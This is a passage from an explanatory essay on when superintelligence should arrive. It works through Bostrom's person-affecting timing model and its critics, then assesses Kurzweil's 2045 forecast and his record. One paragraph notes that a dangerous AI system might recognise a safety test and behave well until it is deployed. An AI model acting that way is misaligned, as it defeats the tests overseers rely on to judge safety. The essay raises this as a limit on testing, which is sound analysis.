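- k is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability, so that after t years it is P₀e^(−kt). A fall of 10% a year means k = 0.105.

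If the launch happens after t years, a person alive today can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P₀e^(−kt)) ÷ m₁

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second part multiplies their chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is highest where its slope is zero. Writing P for the risk at that moment, this happens when

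kP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the amount by which another year of safety work would reduce the risk. On the right, m₀(1 − P) is the chance that a person would die during that year and miss a launch that would have worked. The small m₁ is there because a year of waiting is also a year of life. Solving for P gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount future years at a rate ρ, the rule becomes

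P* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + k)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Without discounting:

P* = 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304 = 18.6%

wait = ln(0.5 ÷ 0.186) ÷ 0.105 = 9.4 years

With a 3% discount rate, P* is 15.1% and the wait is 11.3 years. Both waits match Bostrom's tables, and the rule is equivalent to the formula in his Appendix A, which solves directly for the time. In the undiscounted case, waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. But in this model, about a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch, and the rest would still face an 18.6% risk of being killed.

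Bostrom's results without discounting show how the wait depends on the starting risk and the speed of safety work:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
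| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety work can both shorten the wait. If the risk barely falls, people die while they wait and gain little in return. With a starting risk of 50%, under the formula, it is best to launch at once unless safety work cuts the risk by at least 2.3% a year. If the risk falls very fast, people should wait for a much lower risk, but they reach it sooner. For the same starting risk, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% to 8% a year.

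One reader complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that with a million the model would have favored an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Under the formula, however, a million years of life raises P* only from 18.6% to 19.2% and shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the gain is very large, making it larger changes little, just as the number of future lives cancelled out in "Astronomical Waste".

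The death rate before launch matters much more, and the model's assumption about it is a serious weakness. Bostrom gives everybody a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is a little under 0.8% of the world's population. Most people are not old, and their risk of dying will be highest decades from now. The harm from waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year, so the model exaggerates the harm from a short delay. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for today's population getting older, the target risk falls to about 8% and the wait grows from 9.4 years to about 17.

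Bostrom also tests other ways of valuing a long life. If safety work has stalled, discounting future years at 3% a year lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72%. He then accounts for how people value extra years. Most would value ten more years more in a life of 30 years than in one of 1,390, and few would stake their lives on a coin flip that could only double the time they had left. Using estimates from health economics, he applies a curve on which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times.

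With all three adjustments, the 50% case gives a wait of 8.4 years, after which the launch would still have a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom describes delays like this as modest.

### Speed first, then a short pause

These calculations assume that AGI is ready to launch today and that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases, before and after AGI becomes available. In the first phase researchers can study only weaker systems, so they have the sparrows' problem of learning to tame an owl they don't have. Once AGI is available, they can examine the real system and use it to help with their research, which he expects to produce a "safety windfall".

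In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. When AGI arrives, the rate rises to 70% a year for about three and a half months, then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the five years of early work reduce it to 39%, and a 1.3-year pause to work with the real system nearly halves that, to 20%. Under the model, it is then best to launch, because further safety progress is too slow to make up for the deaths that occur during the wait.

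Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase. In the same scenario, the best plan is to skip those five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of about 26%. The risk is six percentage points higher than after working through the first phase, but the launch comes five years sooner. Bostrom's general advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though with a starting risk of 80%, speeding up is no longer the best plan in the model.

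All of this depends on the windfall, and the rates are Bostrom's guesses. If safety work went no faster with the real system than before, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it. The model also assumes that developers can choose how long to pause, but a race to AGI could take away that choice. Bostrom acknowledges that the leaders are currently a few months ahead at most, so a company that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead before the pause was over.

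In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. Its starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. Its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that point. If AGI were available today, the first test would come after about two months, when the average risk had fallen to 40%. A pass would lower the estimate to about 24%, and a failure would raise it to about 64%.

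The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date. In the scenario with AGI five years away, the average pause is 1.1 years for a system that started with a 1% risk and 5.5 years for one that started at 99%. Testing doesn't always make the launch safer. In one scenario it shortens the average pause by about two years but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%, because in the model the time saved is worth more than the added risk.

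Bostrom warns that tests help only if decision-makers act on the results. Tests also have to measure what they are meant to. In Bostrom's model, a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test than a safe one, but a capable dangerous system might recognise the test and behave well until it was deployed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says there is growing evidence that today's systems are starting to develop the situational awareness this would require. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model.

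### The old, the sick and the young

Bostrom points out that people's interests in the timing differ. Anyone who is old or seriously ill may die during a delay that a young person would easily survive. People whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

Under his formula, old and young people would want to wait for very different lengths of time, a conflict hidden by an average over the whole population. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Somebody in their late eighties, with about a 10% chance of dying each year, would want to wait only four months. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the model assumes after launch, so launching now would not make them any safer. Unless they also expected a much better life, they would do best to wait until age had raised their own risk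 of dying.

Many ethicists give extra weight to people who are worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so giving extra weight to the poor doesn't reverse the conclusion. In response to the objection that the old have already had their share of life, Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived less time.

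Bostrom responds at more length to what he calls the "full cup" view, that people gain little from living much past 70. If this view is right, the old lose little by waiting, while the young could lose decades in a failed launch, so the best date is much later. He thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He notes that even now, many very old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

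Bostrom expects people's concern for their families to have little net effect on how long they would want to wait. Grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe, which favours delay, but younger people also want their parents and grandparents to live, which favours moving sooner, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This argument covers only affection between people alive today, so it leaves out a grandparent's wish for the family to continue after all of them have died.

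Better medicine could remove much of the pressure to launch early. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most of them would live to see it. Readers pointed out that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a slowdown in ageing is. He replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far and that a new treatment might take a long time to reach most of the world. He agreed that faster progress would justify a longer wait, and added that AI might bring it about before superintelligence arrives, which would be another reason to pause late.

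### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm, since nobody can simply choose a date for superintelligence. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to try again when it would help. Governments might pass rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger. Work might move to secret programmes, less careful countries or the military, or one country might accuse another of cheating on an agreement. If campaigners warn of disaster and none comes, people may ignore later warnings. The campaign could also turn violent, or push AI companies to unite defensively and sideline their own safety researchers.

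Long pauses carry further risks. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Enforcing a ban could require dangerous powers of surveillance and control. A temporary pause could also become permanent, especially if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to threats that more advanced AI might have helped prevent.

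One LessWrong reader argued that some of these are reasons to design a pause well. If companies continue in secret, the pause has failed, but that doesn't show that a successful one would be harmful. This is a fair criticism of the list as a case against pausing in general. But the list is useful to people deciding whether to campaign for a pause, because they have to consider the chance of getting a bad one. Bostrom also acknowledges that a failed campaign might do some good, for example by attracting more money for safety research.

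Bostrom is most favourable to a pause by a single leading company that uses its advantage to take more precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement system, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk that officials would exempt the military or never lift it. A worldwide ban might close those gaps, but if it lasted too long, development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom sees some promise in more limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. The section "What to do while the date is unknown" covers the pauses that AI companies tried in 2026.

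### What existing people want

The most persistent objection is that the model leaves out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that the model also misses much of what existing people care about. They want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, but the model counts only how long they live and how good those years are. Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs the forum, proposed asking politicians how bad it would be if everybody became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. He was confident that practically all of them would call it a catastrophe, whereas by the paper's standard the loss of every future generation would not matter.

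Bostrom answered that he was not claiming that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks that it may be one part of a more complicated morality and that working out what each part implies is a sensible way to make progress. He also doubted that governments care much about the far future, since they spend far more on the present population than on preventing climate change and often leave debts to the next generation. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

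Even a little concern for later generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer. With a starting risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months in the original model and 11 years in the altered one. The longer wait lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008. By the formula, it also lowers the risk of extinction at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. The short waits are therefore less firmly established than they look in the tables, since in this case existing people would give up relatively little to remove about two-thirds of the risk.

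Habryka also argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result. Suppose an alchemist in 1500 had a potion with a 90% chance of killing everyone on Earth and a 10% chance of letting them all live for 1,400 years. Drinking it would raise average life expectancy to 140 years, so it would be the right choice under the simple model. Bostrom defended the person-affecting view, but his replies didn't address this case. A strict defender of the view could say that nobody is wronged by never being born. But anyone who is glad that the people of 1500 had no such potion has a reason not to rely on that view alone when deciding about AI.

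Another reader noticed a footnote under which the risk can mean the share of the population that a launch would kill. The simple model would then give a 97% chance of killing everyone the same score as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance. He added that a lottery leaving some people dead and others with immense lifespans would be very unequal. Both points are reasonable, but the model's numbers include neither.

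Several critics thought the paper's language went beyond its assumptions. In the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. Patients also choose surgery for themselves, and a failed operation doesn't kill their children. Bostrom pointed to the words "existing people" in the title and to his statement that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In an important sentence of the PDF on his website, he writes that "it becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the copy on LessWrong has "plausible". "Plausible" fits better because the result depends so much on the numbers a reader puts in.

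Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, finds the paper reckless. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He regards it as an especially dangerous kind of paternalism to say that such people don't understand their own interests. He thinks AI developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they create a superintelligence, and he calls it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom never mentions consent.

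Bostrom gave a partial answer when Kulveit raised a similar point. He said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that such an analysis can also inform a decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. He also expected the real decision to come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate. His answer explains why the calculation might be useful, but it does not show that anyone has the right to act on it for everybody else.

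Häggström also worries about how people will use the paper, and says the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. Readers may take it as an argument for racing ahead, he says, while Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one view implies. Kulveit expected the same thing, and Bostrom agreed that it was plausible.

### Has he reversed "Astronomical Waste"?

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that one percentage point less existential risk was worth a delay of about ten million years. Now he recommends waiting a few months or years. The two positions are compatible because the earlier argument took an impersonal view, and Bostrom acknowledged even then that speed would matter much more if only existing people counted.

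Under the waiting rule, the wait can be much longer on the impersonal view than on the person-affecting view. Suppose the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. On the person-affecting view, this gave a wait of 9.4 years. On the impersonal view, individual deaths during the wait hardly affect the total, because new people are born. The main danger in waiting is that some other disaster ends civilisation first. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), people should wait until the risk from AI was below 1%, which would take about 38 years. If there were no other dangers, and each year of delay lost only a billionth of the future, the wait would be about 170 years. Safety work would probably slow down long before then, so the 38-year and 170-year figures are only illustrative.

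Bostrom has therefore not refuted his earlier argument. In the note that opens the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but set it aside to keep the paper from growing longer, and that this work "might never get done". In the discussion he observed that several of his earlier papers focused mostly on the impersonal view, and asked whether those deserved the same condemnation. His question is a good reply to anyone who objects to studying one view at a time. Häggström answers that Bostrom is responsible for which analysis he publishes first, because people may build superintelligence before he gets to the other one.

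Häggström sees an earlier hint of this more hopeful side in *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's 2024 book. It argues that human life could remain meaningful even if superintelligence ended scarcity and the need to work, though Häggström suspects that most readers will find the world it describes unappealing. The 2026 paper's results also depend on how good life would be after the launch. If people found it only a tenth as good as life today, the 97% limit in the simple model would fall to 71%. Bostrom is optimistic about how good life could be if superintelligence goes well, but he is much less definite about whether it will, and runs his model for starting risks from 1% to 99% without choosing between them.

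## Kurzweil's case for a singularity by 2045 that benefits people

Ray Kurzweil, unlike Bostrom, predicts both when the singularity will happen and how it will turn out. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029, and in 2005 he predicted a singularity in 2045 that would leave people far better off. He has not changed either date. Kurzweil is an inventor who built music synthesizers and reading machines for blind people. According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, he began studying technological trends because he saw no point in researching anything that existing or imminent computers couldn't support.

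### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that most people forecast badly because they expect progress to continue at its recent pace. Even experts make this mistake, he says, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He thinks the overall rate of technological progress doubles about every ten years. He estimates that all the progress of the twentieth century would have taken only 20 to 25 years at the rate of the year 2000, and that the progress of the twenty-first would take about 20,000 years at that rate.

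Kurzweil attributes accelerating progress to a feedback loop. Engineers use the best tools of one generation to design the next, so better tools bring faster improvement. As a technology becomes more useful, people also spend more on it, which speeds up its development further. Progress with any one method follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then leveling off as the method reaches its limits. But the approaching limits push researchers to find a new method, and growth continues.

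Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to the personal computers in use when he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the last of the five technologies, so the trend could continue after Moore's law ends.

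Kurzweil claims to predict the overall course of technology, but not which company or design will win. He compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict very well even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

He also gives a simple mathematical model. Computing power per dollar rises in proportion to what engineers know about building computers, and their knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power they have. Together these produce ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the doubling time itself gets shorter. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data has this property:

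calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

The formula gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 10²⁶ for 2049. It implies a doubling time of 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045, so the forecast depends on a growth rate that keeps rising.

### The calculation behind 2045

To turn computing power into a date, Kurzweil needs to know how much of it a brain uses. In 2001 he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, rounds this down to 10¹⁶ and expects $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the rest of the argument from the book. Kurzweil assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and that by the mid-2040s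 $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Then:

all human brains: 10¹⁰ people × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second

computing built in one year: (10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

ratio: 10³⁵ ÷ 10²⁶ = 10⁹

Kurzweil projects that in the mid-2040s, people will add a billion times the computing capacity of all human brains every year. He considers that change profound enough to count as the singularity, but doesn't explain why the threshold is a billion. By his own figures, the capacity added each year would match that of all human brains in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts finds it unclear why that would not already be a profound disruption.

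Getting from 10¹⁶ in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 takes 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. Computing has not improved that fast. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computing power per dollar was doubling about every year, which would have multiplied it by about 260,000 by 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is one doubling every 16 months. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares Kurzweil's data with his 2005 forecast and finds that computing per dollar in 2023 was about a hundredth of what he had predicted.

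He nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". In 2001 he stressed that his points curved upwards on a logarithmic chart. In 2024 he told Science Friday that they formed "an absolutely straight line". A straight line on that chart still means exponential growth, but without the acceleration that produced his figure of 10²⁶ for the 2040s.

The table shows when annual production of computing power would reach Kurzweil's billionfold threshold if spending stayed at a trillion dollars a year, starting from 10¹⁴ calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023.

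| Doubling time | Brain needs 10¹⁴ | Brain needs 10¹⁶ | Brain needs 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2048 | 2053 | 2055 |
| 12 months | 2056 | 2063 | 2066 |
| 16 months | 2067 | 2076 | 2081 |
| 24 months | 2089 | 2103 | 2109 |

Kurzweil is right that a large error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by relatively few years. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error moves it by a little over three years. The doubling time matters much more. At the pace since 2005, computing would reach his threshold about three decades later than he predicted. Computing per dollar would have to double every six or seven months from its 2023 level to reach the threshold in 2045.

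The slower pace delays his earlier milestone far less. One year's production of computing power would need only ten more doublings from 2023 to match all human brains. At 16 months each, that would happen in about 2036, a few years late. Someone who thinks this milestone is the important one can accept the slower pace and still expect enormous change soon.

Bostrom used similar hardware reasoning for his 1998 estimate, which supplies the table's 10¹⁷ column, but he concluded only that superintelligence might come early enough to be worth preparing for. Kurzweil uses the trend to predict dates, so he has to be right about the hardware, the software and the brain.

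### Why he expects it to go well

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI by connecting their brains to it and thinking partly with it. When he received an alumni award in October 2025, he said that in the 2030s robots the size of molecules would enter the brain through its capillaries and link it to computers in the cloud. "Think of it like having a phone, but in your brain," he said, according to *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), a report by MIT's humanities and social sciences school. By 2045, he said, the merger would expand human intelligence a millionfold.

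In 2005 Kurzweil calculated the same date for a different singularity, in which new machine intelligence would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. The new version suits his optimism better, because a superintelligence that is part of you has no separate interests to pursue against yours. He thinks even a machine without a biological part would continue human civilisation, because it would descend from human culture and design.

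He also expects the change to come gradually and to reach nearly everyone. He says people will arrive at the singularity through "a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope", and reject technologies that fail to meet their needs. In his account, new technologies start out expensive and work poorly, then become cheap and work well. In 2005 he put the lag between rich early users and everyone else at about ten years, and expected it to shrink to five years and then to two or three. His example was mobile phones, which did spread roughly as he expected.

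Kurzweil also promises much longer lives. He told the MIT audience that by about 2032, people who look after their health will gain a year of life expectancy from medical progress for every year they live. Bostrom says such a slowdown in ageing would justify a long wait for superintelligence, so if Kurzweil is right, his prediction could support a much slower approach than he recommends.

Kurzweil expects machines to match people in 2029 and then "soar past" them, but he doesn't expect people to merge fully with machines until 2045. For up to sixteen years, people would live alongside machines more intelligent than themselves, and the merger could not protect them from what those machines did before it was complete. He also expects the machine part of a merged mind to predominate in the 2030s, because it keeps growing while biological intelligence stays fixed. Merging would therefore help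 people only if the machine part were still guided by what they wanted.

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that superhuman intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who refuse to merge with machines, and that looking after these people would take only a trivial portion of the machines' intellectual power. His prediction assumes that the machines will want to help the people who depend on them.

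### What he says about danger

Kurzweil has written about catastrophic risks for decades. In 2001 he predicted that progress would "literally get out of our control", and that people would lose the illusion that they could switch it off. When the computer scientist Bill Joy urged people to give up the most dangerous technologies, Kurzweil opposed the remedy but defended Joy against critics who called the dangers impossible. One of them, a Nobel laureate, said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil answered that progress was accelerating, so a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years.

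In 2005 Kurzweil thought the most urgent threat was an engineered virus that spread easily, killed most of its victims and stayed hidden for a long time. He warned that the means to make one were much more widespread than the means to build an atomic bomb. He proposed to the US Congress a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to quickly sequence any new virus, design a drug against it and mass-produce the drug.

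Kurzweil takes this approach to danger in general. He wants people to put "a few more stones on the defense side of the scale" rather than abandon a technology, because a ban would deprive them of its benefits and drive the work underground, out of reach of the scientists who could build defences. His approach closely resembles Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective technologies, though Bostrom is also willing to slow dangerous ones.

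Kurzweil would use nanotechnology against viruses and strong AI against rogue nanotechnology, but this approach works less well against AI itself. In the questions and answers he published for the 2005 book, an imaginary interviewer asks what will protect people from a pathological AI. "A yet more intelligent AI," he answers. The interviewer compares this to the story of a universe resting on an endless stack of turtles, and Kurzweil replies that history shows the more intelligent civilisation prevails. But even if the more intelligent AI won, it would protect people only if it were on their side.

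Kurzweil expects AI to develop within human society and reflect its values, so he thinks the best protection is to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge. The idea that AI will reflect human values is more plausible now that companies train AI systems on human writing, and the section "Whether a good outcome can be expected by default" examines how far it is true. In 2025 Kurzweil called technology a double-edged sword and said that the threats from AI "must be taken seriously", but he thought people were doing so and were "not doomed to fail" at controlling them.

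### Can the trend continue?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, shares much of Kurzweil's outlook. In his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, he agrees that people should overcome disease and death if they can, and that sufficiently witty and original machines would deserve rights. But he sees human progress as a few fragile victories, and he points out that advances in transport and energy seemed to have slowed. He acknowledges that Kurzweil knows every exponential flattens eventually, but they disagree about whether that will happen before the singularity.

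Kurzweil replies that only individual technologies level off. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they turned to transistors. He thinks the final limits are too distant to matter much this century, since physics would allow a two-pound computer 10¹⁶ times as powerful as all human brains together. This is a good answer to the claim that progress in computing must end with Moore's law, but it doesn't guarantee that a replacement will arrive on time. Four successful transitions are a small sample, and growth since 2005 has continued more slowly than he forecast.

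Kurzweil's law has much less support outside computing. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that US productivity grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019, when an approaching singularity should have made growth speed up. Kurzweil would reply that biology, energy and manufacturing speed up once they become information technologies. Genome sequencing did, and its cost fell by about 99.997%. But in 2005 he also expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing in the 2010s, and cheap sequencing was not enough to achieve that.

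### Where the software comes from

Kurzweil has always accepted that a computer as fast as a brain isn't necessarily intelligent, and he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected researchers to get the software mainly by copying the brain. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and scientists soon turned new data into working models, so he thought it conservative to predict effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

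The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confused collecting data with understanding it, since data might grow exponentially while insight grew at a steady pace. Kurzweil's favourite counterexample is the Human Genome Project. He told The Christian Science Monitor in 2008 that halfway through the project, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome, but they were doubling the amount every year, so they needed only seven more doublings to finish. The example shows how badly people can misjudge exponential progress towards a known target. Genome researchers knew how many letters they had to read, but nobody knew how many discoveries it would take to get from a brain scan to a mind, so nobody could tell when they were 1% of the way there.

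Aaronson made a similar point about his own field, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly but have no idea how long it will take to solve. When pressed for a guess, he said that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia. In the comments under his post, Yudkowsky agreed that Moore's law could not be used to predict when a breakthrough in AI would come, but told Aaronson that he was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight had looked fifty years off or impossible even when it was five years off.

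Yudkowsky's criticism has held up best. Researchers did not produce a working model of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, so Kurzweil was wrong about the main route to AI. Aaronson's guess of centuries now looks much too long. Companies built today's AI by training large neural networks on text, which Kurzweil had mentioned in 2001 as a lesser possibility. He predicted that computers would learn to read by themselves in the 2010s and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. He was a few years early, but it is one of his most impressive predictions. The success of this method also gives some support to his belief that cheap computing would lead to advances in software, since the training needed enormous amounts of computing.

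### The comparison with religion

Critics have long compared belief in the singularity to religion, because believers expect eternal life, an end to suffering and a great transformation on a known date. Aaronson refers to a "Singulatarian religion" and uses the popular phrase "Rapture of the Nerds". John Horgan, a science journalist, argued in 2008 that the singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision, and that neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding how brains produce minds. Douglas Hofstadter complained in 2007 that Kurzweil blended good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that readers could hardly separate them.

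Kurzweil doesn't much mind the comparison. He describes evolution as a spiritual process that moves towards the qualities people attribute to God, such as unlimited knowledge, beauty and love. When his imaginary interviewer asks whether he is playing God, he says he is trying to play a human, because solving problems is what humans do.

The comparison to religious hope gives readers a reason to check Kurzweil's forecast for wishful thinking, though a forecast can resemble a religious hope and still be correct. Kurzweil has strong personal reasons to want his dates to be right. He was born in 1948 and hopes to live long enough to benefit. He also hopes to talk to an AI re-creation of his dead father. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that the re-creation would be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live".

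The critics' expectations need checking too. In 2023 Hofstadter said that recent AI systems had overturned his belief that machines were very far from rivalling human thought, and that this frightened him. His view on timing had moved closer to Kurzweil's, but he did not share Kurzweil's optimism about the outcome.

### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil claims that 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were accurate, according to *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*. His business partner Peter Diamandis was still repeating the figure in 2026, in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. Kurzweil scored the predictions himself, rating 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", a category for those that came true a year or two late.

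Volunteers from the LessWrong forum gave Kurzweil's predictions much lower scores, which *Halfway to the Singularity* summarises. They split the predictions from his 1999 book into separate claims and judged each one.

| Scorer | Predictions for | Claims | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | mostly 2009 | 147 | 86% | not comparable |
| LessWrong volunteers, 2012 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
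| LessWrong volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers found the remaining claims too unclear to judge. The first two rows differ partly because they cover different lists and because Kurzweil allowed for lateness, but these reasons probably don't explain the whole gap. Kurzweil also had an obvious interest in a high score, so the volunteers' figures are more trustworthy.

These results don't make Kurzweil a bad forecaster. Many of his claims were specific and surprising in 1999, such as that people would buy most music and books without any physical object, or that electronic devices would leave a detailed trail of everyone's movements. Someone guessing at random among such claims would do far worse than 42%. Several predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, which suggests that he often gets the direction of change right but expects it too soon.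 In *Accelerating Intelligence*, for instance, he wrote that computers would "disappear" by 2009 and that glasses and contact lenses would project images onto people's retinas. Such displays exist, but most people still look at screens.

### How 2029 looks now

Kurzweil has repeatedly declined to change his predicted date for human-level AI (AGI). In a 2026 podcast reported in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he noted that Elon Musk expected AGI in 2026, but said that people would see many things that year that reminded them of AGI without yet being convinced. He thought 2027 or 2028 was possible but still predicted 2029. He expects people to argue for three or four years about whether AGI has arrived before they agree that the question is settled.

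Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be twenty years away. Quiggin, an Australian economist, reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005 and sees the same claims returning. Bostrom observed the same pattern among many AI forecasters, but it doesn't fit Kurzweil, whose estimate fell from thirty years in 1999 to three in 2026.

Kurzweil's date was once extreme but is now fairly ordinary. Ord's median for transformative AI is nine years later, while Irving thinks that superintelligence itself could arrive by 2029. Whether Kurzweil is right may depend on the test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, under rules that let each judge question each contestant for two hours. A machine might pass such a test and still be unable to do many people's jobs, or it might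 be able to do most of their jobs and still fail the test.

If he wins, he will have made one of the best long-range technology forecasts on record, but a singularity by 2045 will still be uncertain. *Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that merging people with AI by then would require a brain interface with millions or tens of millions of channels. Surgeons and regulators would have to approve it, and healthy people would have to want it. Faster AI research might help with the engineering, but approval and demand are much harder to speed up.

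## AI company leaders on a near and manageable singularity

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They expect AI to overtake people at least as soon as Kurzweil does, but they base this on the systems their companies already sell rather than on his curve of hardware prices. Both have long defended releasing AI in steps and learning from each one, though in 2026 both decided that the steps were coming too fast.

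### A change that feels ordinary from inside

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He was struck by how ordinary this felt. Robots weren't walking the streets and people still died of disease, he wrote, yet developers had built systems smarter than people in many ways. He thought the least likely part of the work, finding the scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4, was already done. He expected systems that could reach new insights to arrive in 2026, and thought robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

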